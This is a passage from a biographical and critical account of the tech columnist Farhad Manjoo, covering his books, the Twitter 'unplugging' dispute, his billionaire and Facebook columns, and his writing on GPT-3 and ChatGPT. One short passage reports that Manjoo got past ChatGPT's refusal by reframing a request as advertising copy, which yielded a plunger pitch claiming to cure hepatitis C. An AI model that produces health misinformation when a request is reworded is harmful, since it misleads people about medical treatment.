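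*True Enough* had explained false beliefs mainly by what people choose to read and watch. In the Facebook article, the company's software chose much of what people saw, based on their earlier choices. That made the company partly responsible, but Manjoo saw a problem with asking it to act. Manjoo told Fresh Air that if Facebook began deciding which stories were true, it would become "something like the ministry of information" in every country where it operated. In Recode Decode's *New York Times tech columnist Farhad Manjoo explains the 'Frightful Five'* (2018), a podcast recorded at Berkeley, Manjoo made the same argument about the Five in general, saying that solving the problems these companies had caused would mean giving them even more power.

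The dilemma is real, and Manjoo did not claim to have a solution. The claim about the election was less secure. On Fresh Air, Manjoo took it as given that news on Facebook and Google had affected the result, a less careful position than the magazine's "nagging feeling." Facebook reached two billion people a month, but the size of its audience does not show that what people read there changed anyone's vote.

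By then, Manjoo no longer assumed that a new product was probably better than the old one and would therefore do some good. In the interview, Manjoo described starting from skepticism instead, and gave Google's search engine as an example. Free information for everyone had sounded like an obvious benefit, but a person searching for the September 11 attacks or the shape of the Earth could now find conspiracy theories near the top of the results. Many of Manjoo's colleagues went through the same change, which Manjoo later discussed with Slate journalists on If Then's *Why Tech Journalists Took Off Their Rose-Colored Glasses*.

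### The second book and the Loeb Award

The book that Manjoo had been writing for Simon & Schuster since at least 2013 was supposed to bring this material together. Manjoo was still working on it during the October 2017 interview and had not finished it by November 2018, when the Times announced Manjoo's move to its opinion department. *NY Times tech columnist Manjoo moves to opinion section* (Roush, 2018) reproduced the announcement, which described a book about the efforts of Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google "to rule the business world." That was the original list of four, without Microsoft, although Terry Gross, the host of Fresh Air, had said a year earlier that the book covered all five.

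The book apparently never came out. Leading Authorities, Manjoo's speakers' bureau, still said in a speaker sheet issued during the coronavirus pandemic that Manjoo was writing it, but the bureau may have been reusing an old paragraph. A later biography on a podcast guest page and the book catalogue BookWyrm both list only *True Enough*. It is unclear whether Manjoo abandoned the project or just never finished it.

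On June 25, 2018, Manjoo shared the Gerald Loeb Award for Breaking News, one of the best-known prizes in business journalism, with Mike Isaac, Kevin Roose and Ashwin Seshagiri (UCLA Anderson, 2018). They won for "Ouster at Uber", the Times's coverage of the fall of Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in June 2017. The Times won three Loebs that night (Roush, 2018). The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW) also gave Isaac and Manjoo an honorable mention for their Uber coverage, behind The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the merger of CVS and Aetna.

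### "Unplugged from Twitter"

Three months before the Loeb ceremony, Manjoo had been in trouble over a much lighter piece, "For Two Months, I Got My News From Print Newspapers. Here's What I Learned," which the Times published on March 7, 2018. Manjoo wrote that in January they had turned off news notifications, "unplugged from Twitter and other social networks" and begun home delivery of the Times, The Wall Street Journal and the San Francisco Chronicle, plus The Economist. Manjoo still allowed podcasts, email newsletters, books and magazine articles. The piece summarized the lessons in three rules modeled on the food writer Michael Pollan's: "Get news. Not too quickly. Avoid social."

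Manjoo explained the reasoning in an interview with Bob Garfield of On the Media, a public radio program about journalism. Manjoo said that on Twitter, people see everyone's reaction to a story before the story itself. A newspaper came without those reactions, and it carried more foreign news than Manjoo's Twitter feed, which was mostly about Trump. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that February, Manjoo had been glad to miss the early rumors and hoaxes. But Manjoo also felt they had missed something about the surviving students' social media campaign for gun control, and would have understood it better "if I was on Twitter."

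Dan Mitchell, a journalist in Oakland, examined 58 days of Manjoo's public Twitter feed for *The Times tech columnist 'unplugged' from the internet. Except he didn't*, published by Columbia Journalism Review on March 9, 2018. Manjoo had tweeted on 53 of those days, and the other five all fell on weekends. In the first two weeks of February, Manjoo averaged more than fifteen tweets a day. Mitchell estimated the total at many hundreds of tweets and perhaps more than a thousand.

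Manjoo replied by email that the column clearly meant "unplugged" from Twitter as a source of news. Mitchell answered that the column had not said so, and that on most days Manjoo had been reposting news stories and commenting on other people's posts about the news. In February, for instance, Manjoo had shared a thread by the Fox News host Sean Hannity and told followers to read it. A Times spokesperson said the paper did not consider the statement false and would not correct it.

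Three days later, Joshua Benton published a more detailed check in Nieman Lab's *The ❤️ of the matter* (2018). Michael Young, Digg's chief technology officer, had downloaded the account's activity directly from Twitter, back to December 1, which gave Benton an ordinary month for comparison. Benton divided each day into 288 five-minute blocks and marked the ones when Manjoo had tweeted or liked a tweet. He considered likes the better measure of time spent, because a person has to read tweets to like them.

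In December, Manjoo had been active on Twitter in all but 32 of the 248 hours between nine and five, including weekends and holidays. The cutback began around January 15, about seven weeks before the column came out. After that, Manjoo went only one day, February 25, without tweeting or liking anything, and was about as active on some days as in December. But activity fell noticeably in the second halves of January and February, especially in the evenings. From February 18 to 26, Manjoo posted only 21 tweets, 15 of them through Nuzzel, an app that collects the links shared most by a user's Twitter contacts.

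Benton also gave a total of 2,706 tweets, but that seems to include December, so it is probably not the number Manjoo sent while supposedly unplugged. The total averages about 27 a day over the 99 days from December 1 to March 9, so even the fifteen or so a day that Mitchell found in early February would be a reduction.

The charge that Manjoo misdescribed the experiment is correct. Someone who posts fifteen times a day hasn't unplugged from Twitter. The narrower meaning Manjoo offered afterwards does not quite work either, since Manjoo was sharing and discussing news there, and Nuzzel is a way of getting news from Twitter. Benton was right that the paper owed readers at least a clarification, which would have taken one sentence.

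The counts do not disprove the headline's claim, though, because Manjoo could have tweeted every day and still have learned most of the news from print. There is also little sign that Manjoo meant to deceive readers. The tweets were public, Mitchell himself thought Manjoo probably believed the account, and Garfield's introduction to the radio interview already mentioned that Manjoo "still played around on Twitter." The advice still holds in a weaker form, as a case for using Twitter less. Benton found it easy to believe that a cutback of this size would bring the benefits Manjoo described, although readers thought Manjoo had given Twitter up.

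On the Media removed the interview from its March 9 program. Its note on *Like We Used To Do* (2018) said further reporting had "revealed that he did no such thing." That was harsher than the evidence supported, because Manjoo had at least subscribed to the papers and cut back. The program kept the original interview available separately and had Manjoo back on March 13 to explain. WBEZ's *Did Farhad "Unplug"?* summarized the result as a "rather involved definition" of "unplug" and an admission that old habits die hard.

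Manjoo had argued in their own defense that they posted on Twitter without relying on it for news. Less than a year later, in WBUR's *A Call For Journalists To Stop Tweeting* (2019), Manjoo advised other journalists to do nearly the reverse by reading Twitter more and posting less.

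## Opinion columnist at The New York Times, and work since (2018 to 2026)

By the time Manjoo gave that advice, they had left the newsroom. On November 27, 2018, the Times's opinion editors announced that Manjoo would join them on December 17 and start writing a column in the new year. Manjoo would stay in Northern California and keep writing about technology, but the editors wanted the column to cover broader subjects. In the memo, which Roush reproduced, the editors mentioned the culture wars and inequalities of wealth and power, and wrote that technology was "changing, and often undermining, society, democracy and the economy."

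Some of the columns had little to do with technology. In "Call Me 'They'", from July 2019, Manjoo asked people to refer to them with the singular "they", while describing themselves as a "stereotypical, cisgender, middle-aged suburban dad." The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia used "Let's Quit Fetishizing the Single-Family Home", from February 2020, in its 2021 school-leaving exam. Some of the students heckled Manjoo afterwards, including one who declared the columnist banned from the state with immediate effect.

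Manjoo also continued to write about the technology industry. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted many of these columns in English, including one on the chip maker Intel and one on a Senate bill against health misinformation. Manjoo's strongest praise for the bill was that "it means well." Manjoo opened another column by expressing surprise that President Biden had made them feel slightly sorry for Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook.

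### Abolishing billionaires

Manjoo took up a much more political subject within weeks of starting. In the New York Times column *Abolish Billionaires*, published on February 6, 2019, they argued that billionaires should not exist, or at least not in their present numbers and with their present power. The idea came from a short post by Tom Scocca, editor of the blog Hmm Daily. Scocca thought a billion dollars was far more than anyone needed or could claim to deserve, and that at some point so much money corrupts, because it buys political power and silences dissent.

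Manjoo also argued that software concentrates wealth in two ways. A popular service attracts more users because it is already popular, which economists call a network effect. A company can also make a product such as Amazon's Alexa once and have it work for everyone, everywhere. A few firms therefore win most of the market, and a few people own much of those firms. Manjoo expected AI to make this worse by creating rich industries that employ few workers. Martin Ford had told them the same thing for the 2011 series on robots.

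The proposal was milder than the title. Manjoo called it a "maximalist" vision to work toward. It mostly meant higher taxes on income, wealth and estates, along with changes to the digital economy and less public admiration for the very rich. Manjoo conceded that the taxes then under discussion would probably leave most billionaires as billionaires.

The column is strongest when it discusses billionaires its readers might want to keep. The philosopher Peter Singer told Manjoo that billionaires generally could not live morally, but he made an exception for Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, who had promised to give away most of their money. Fewer than 200 of the world's 2,200 or so billionaires had signed the same pledge. Manjoo also phoned Tom Steyer, a former hedge-fund investor who was spending his fortune on voter registration, climate change and the campaign to impeach Donald Trump. Steyer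 agreed that the role of money in politics was wrong, but said he had to work within the existing system. Manjoo admired him but still disagreed, because a political system open to generous billionaires is also open to the rest.

The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, published a reply the next day. *Farhad Manjoo Promotes Billionaire Ideology in Proposal to Get Rid of Billionaires* (2019) argued that Manjoo had not been radical enough. It said that technology produces billionaires only with the help of patents and copyrights, which Congress grants and the government enforces by arresting people who ignore them. If any computer maker could install Windows without paying Microsoft, it argued, Bill Gates would be far less rich.

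This is a good point about Microsoft. If the law creates these fortunes, Congress could change the law instead of taxing the money afterwards. The objection works less well for Facebook. Even if anyone could legally copy its software, most people would stay where their friends were, so network effects, Manjoo's explanation, account for that fortune better than patents do.

The Times also published the opposite case later that month. In *Don't abolish billionaires*, Wilkinson (2019) argued against the same slogan without mentioning Manjoo. He pointed out that the countries where people live longest and most freely all have billionaires, and that Sweden has more of them per person than the United States. He also cited economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create and consumers get the rest.

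Wilkinson showed that a country can have billionaires and still be a very good place to live. But prosperous countries may produce large fortunes without benefiting from them, so the comparison doesn't show whether Sweden would be better or worse off with fewer. Nordhaus's estimate also doesn't cover what rich people do with their political influence, which was half of Manjoo's complaint. Wilkinson agreed with CEPR that patent protection had gone too far.

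### Taking back the advice to join Facebook

In July 2022 the Times published columns by eight of its opinion writers, each about something the writer had got wrong. The introduction, which appears in AllSides' *Eight Times Opinion columnists revisit their incorrect predictions and bad advice* (2022), acknowledged that it was not easy for columnists to reproach themselves in public. Manjoo chose a Slate column from January 2009, when Facebook had 150 million users. In it, Manjoo had told everyone to join and written that there was "no longer any good reason to avoid Facebook."

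In the retraction, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Manjoo gave three reasons for the mistake. One was excitement about Facebook, which worked well, had members who used their real names, and offered better privacy controls than many competitors. Manjoo had felt cut off from relatives in South Africa until many of them joined Facebook in 2007 and 2008, and could not see how that kind of connection could be bad.

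Manjoo had also not considered what would happen once everyone was on it. In 2009 only a third of Americans used phones to go online, so most internet use still happened at a desk. Manjoo had not asked how much one company could learn about people from an app on their phones, or what would happen to public debate if so much of it ran through a single firm.

Finally, Manjoo had trusted the people who ran the industry. The 2009 column came out a week before Barack Obama's inauguration, during a recession that most people blamed on Wall Street, and Silicon Valley looked better by comparison. Obama's regulators later let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. Manjoo admitted that, like many other journalists, they had not criticized those mergers until years later.

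The retraction is less complete than it first appears. Manjoo wrote that they had the matter "exactly backward", but also that it might take decades to know whether social networks had improved society or ruined it, and these claims can't both be quite right. Manjoo could fairly take back only their certainty, and fault themselves for not asking obvious questions a year after publishing a book about how digital media were splitting the public.

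The old column was poor social criticism, but it may have been decent consumer advice. Joining Facebook in 2009 may well have been good for a reader with relatives abroad, as it was for Manjoo. The harms that worried Manjoo in 2022 came from nearly everyone joining, and a single reader who stayed away would have prevented none of them.

In *What we can learn from 8 New York Times columnists*, a blogger who had once made predictions for a living counted Manjoo among the four writers who had changed how they saw the world, and said that Paul Krugman and Thomas Friedman had mostly defended themselves. The blogger thought that all eight had made their mistakes out of optimism.

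### GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT

Manjoo first wrote at length about large language models in July 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These AI systems learn from huge amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. OpenAI had just given a few hundred software developers access to a model called GPT-3, which Manjoo found "amazing, spooky, humbling and more than a little terrifying."

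In the column, reprinted as Gulf News' *Artificial intelligence*, Manjoo explained that earlier models often needed extra training for each job, such as answering an airline's customers, while GPT-3 needed very little. A user typed the beginning of a text and the model continued it. One company was using it to turn a few notes into a polite email, and another to run the characters in a text-based game. The writer Stew Fortier had asked it for an interview in which Obama explained why an all-you-can-eat restaurant had banned him for life, and got a fairly funny one. Manjoo mentioned in passing that people might one day make software "just by telling machines what to do."

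Manjoo's worries were mostly about misuse. GPT-3's creators had listed misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays among the dangers. The model had probably also picked up prejudices from the internet, and it could not reliably tell fact from fiction. Janelle Shane, who writes a blog about AI mistakes, gave it three sentences about whales and could tell which of the sentences it added were original because they were wrong. OpenAI was checking each application and required developers to disclose that a bot had written the text. Manjoo thought these precautions "may be enough for now", and ended with a joke about being put out to pasture. An economics teacher took the joke more seriously. In The Dangerous Economist's *Will computer programs replace newspaper columnists?* (2020), the teacher used the column to illustrate structural unemployment, which includes losing a job to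 a machine.

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Manjoo's column about it, *ChatGPT has a devastating sense of humour*, ran in print on December 17. Manjoo called ChatGPT the first computer they had found fun to talk to. They asked it about the Federal Reserve, the nature of consciousness and whether a hot dog is a sandwich. But they were reluctant to praise or condemn it strongly, because they thought its potential for good and harm was "at least for now, quite limited."

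The column introduced readers to two problems in AI research: hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to make things up, and alignment, which Manjoo defined as an AI's ability to carry out its creators' goals, "in other words, to resist causing harm in the world." Carrying out creators' goals is different from resisting harm, since a system that faithfully served a malicious creator would do the first but not the second. OpenAI had tried to reduce both problems by hiring people to talk to the model and rate its answers, then training it to give more of the kind of answers they rated highly.

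Manjoo thought ChatGPT was unusually modest. It refused to write a poem claiming that vaccines cause autism and wrote one about the benefits of vaccines instead. Manjoo got around its safeguards by asking for advertising copy, and it wrote a pitch for a toilet plunger that supposedly could cure hepatitis C.

Another of Manjoo's tests suggests that ChatGPT's modesty was partly a matter of phrasing. Manjoo asked how much water someone would have to drain from the largest of the Great Lakes to make it the size of the smallest. ChatGPT answered that nobody could, because Lake Superior was already at its "minimum volume", and stuck to this when Manjoo suggested using a pump. It had hedged on the hot dog question, which has no wrong answer, but was confident about the lake, where it was wrong. Manjoo reported the exchange fairly but still called modesty ChatGPT's best feature.

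Manjoo also relied heavily on Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for the view that the company was releasing the product carefully. Five months earlier, Manjoo had said they were wrong about Facebook partly because they had trusted technology executives.

### Working with ChatGPT

By April 2023 Manjoo was using ChatGPT regularly. In *ChatGPT Is Already Changing How I Do My Job* (The New York Times, 2023), they compared the feeling to first using the iPhone, Google search and the internet. None of those had changed anything overnight, Manjoo wrote, but it had been easy to imagine more and more people finding them useful. Manjoo called ChatGPT a jetpack for journalists that was buggy and sometimes crashed, but at its best reduced hours of work to minutes.

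In one of Manjoo's examples, a writer stuck between two parts of an article could paste both into ChatGPT and ask for a transition. The suggestion would probably not be very good, but even a bad idea can get someone writing again. Manjoo found ChatGPT most helpful for single words. They had first written that the jetpack "screams" when it works, knew this was wrong, and asked for other verbs. The top suggestion was "soars." On facts, Manjoo liked the advice of Nicholas Carlson, the editor of Insider, who told his staff to trust ChatGPT as they would a know-it-all at a bar after three drinks, and to check everything.

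*HackGPT, More Like* (2023), a speechwriting blogger's post on Pro Rhetoric, expresses horror that a Times columnist needed software to come up with "soars", and calls this "remedial writing help." It argues that AI had so far helped only terrible writers, and that one powerful example of it helping a serious writer would be more persuasive. The insult partly misses the point, because good writers also forget ordinary words and Manjoo mainly claimed that AI saved him time. But the post is right that his examples are thin, because a better verb and a mediocre transition do not come close to saving hours.

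### "The End of Computer Programming as We Know It"

In June 2023 Manjoo returned to the idea they had mentioned in 2020. "It's the End of Computer Programming as We Know It. (And I Feel Fine.)" borrowed its title from an R.E.M. song and predicted that people would increasingly get software by describing what they wanted in ordinary language, without learning to code. It also predicted that the world would still need people with "advanced coding skills."

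Manjoo had learned some programming as a child on a ZX Spectrum, an early home computer, and part of their argument was that coding had been getting simpler for most of its history. For years, politicians and executives had recommended learning to code as protection against losing a job to technology, but Manjoo thought it silly to expect programmers to escape the automation they were building. Manjoo had worried because their two children found coding boring, but now thought coding might be "as antiquated as my first PC" by the time the children looked for work.

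The column drew more than 700 comments on the Times's site. Programmers also argued about it on Slashdot, a technology forum, under a summary by theodp (2023). One of the highest-rated complaints was that Manjoo was hedging, since the title announced an end but the text said that experts would be fine. The complaint is unfair because the two claims are compatible and both are specific enough to check.

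Other commenters had better objections. Several thought ordinary English was too vague to program in, and that making it precise enough would produce something like a legal contract or a new programming language. Another wrote that the hardest part of the job is often working out what customers want, which AI would not manage for "a good while." Someone replied that this would matter less if AI could write code instantly, because customers could try the result, change their instructions and try again. Another commenter asked where experts would come from in twenty years if companies stopped hiring junior programmers.

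Some of the skeptics went further and said that language models could never write code to a clear specification. The thread itself contained a small piece of evidence against this. A commenter wanted to see how ChatGPT would write a bubble sort, a simple way to sort a list, in the old language BASIC. Two others pasted in its answers, and both would have sorted the list correctly.

The column's forecast looks very good in 2026, at least at Anthropic, whose AI model Claude now writes most of the company's code. That happened within about three years of the column, and it largely refutes the argument that language models could never write code to a clear specification.

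Anthropic builds and sells Claude, so it probably uses the model more heavily than most employers do. Its engineers are also experts. Anthropic's experience therefore supports Manjoo's claim about skilled programmers better than the claim that everyone else could stop learning to code. It does not show how many programmers other companies will need, and the question about junior programmers is still a good one.

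Manjoo does not appear to have taken a public position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or on how governments should regulate it. The 2020 and 2022 columns dealt with misuse, bias and errors. Manjoo approved of precautions that OpenAI had chosen for itself, but we can't infer from this what Manjoo would think of a law.

### After the Times

Manjoo left the Times in 2023, after nearly ten years there. Ahmed (2023) reported the departure on November 22 in *NY Times columnist Manjoo announces departure*, without giving a reason.

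In April 2024, more than ten years after leaving Slate, Manjoo returned with an occasional column about interesting things Manjoo had read on Reddit. It was called "r/Farhad," in imitation of the way Reddit labels its discussion forums. In the first column, Manjoo wrote of being both thrilled and haunted by finding an ideal place to watch strangers embarrass themselves. The column ran until the end of the year.

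Manjoo also became a minor authority on writing with AI. Dixit interviewed them for *ChatGPT for Writers*, a guide to how professional writers used the program. Manjoo still used it mostly to find words, largely in place of dictionaries, thesauruses and long Google searches. It was also good at finishing analogies when Manjoo had only half of one.

Manjoo gave the fullest account of their method in April 2025, when they demonstrated it on the podcast "How I AI." *How I AI* (Vo, 2025), the host's written version, divided the method into research, word choice and early criticism of drafts. Research was the main change since 2022, when ChatGPT had no connection to the internet. Manjoo asked ChatGPT for commentary on Trump's tariffs, especially any that favored them, and then whether anyone in the car industry had commented. It returned names, arguments and links. Manjoo treated these as leads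 and used the linked articles as evidence.

To show how they looked for words, Manjoo gave ChatGPT a sentence about a mayor who ignores a polluted lake and eventually has to "pay the piper," hoping to find a less stale phrase. Most of the suggestions were familiar, but Manjoo thought "The devil came to collect" was usable. Manjoo also tried replacing the public's "outrage" with "grief", and ChatGPT's reply was that this would make people sound more sad than angry.

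To get criticism of a draft, Manjoo would paste the first six or seven paragraphs into ChatGPT and ask whether they reached the point quickly enough. It was useful for spotting slow openings and buried arguments, but Manjoo did not rely on it to find deep flaws in the logic. Manjoo did not ask it to write the article, and the reporting and final prose remained Manjoo's own. Lenny's Newsletter's *How this former NYT columnist uses ChatGPT to brainstorm ideas, do research* claimed that AI made writing faster and better. The evidence was Manjoo's own experience, which is a reasonable guide to whether the tool was pleasant to use but weaker evidence that the articles improved.

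There is no sign of new published work by Manjoo from late 2025 or 2026.
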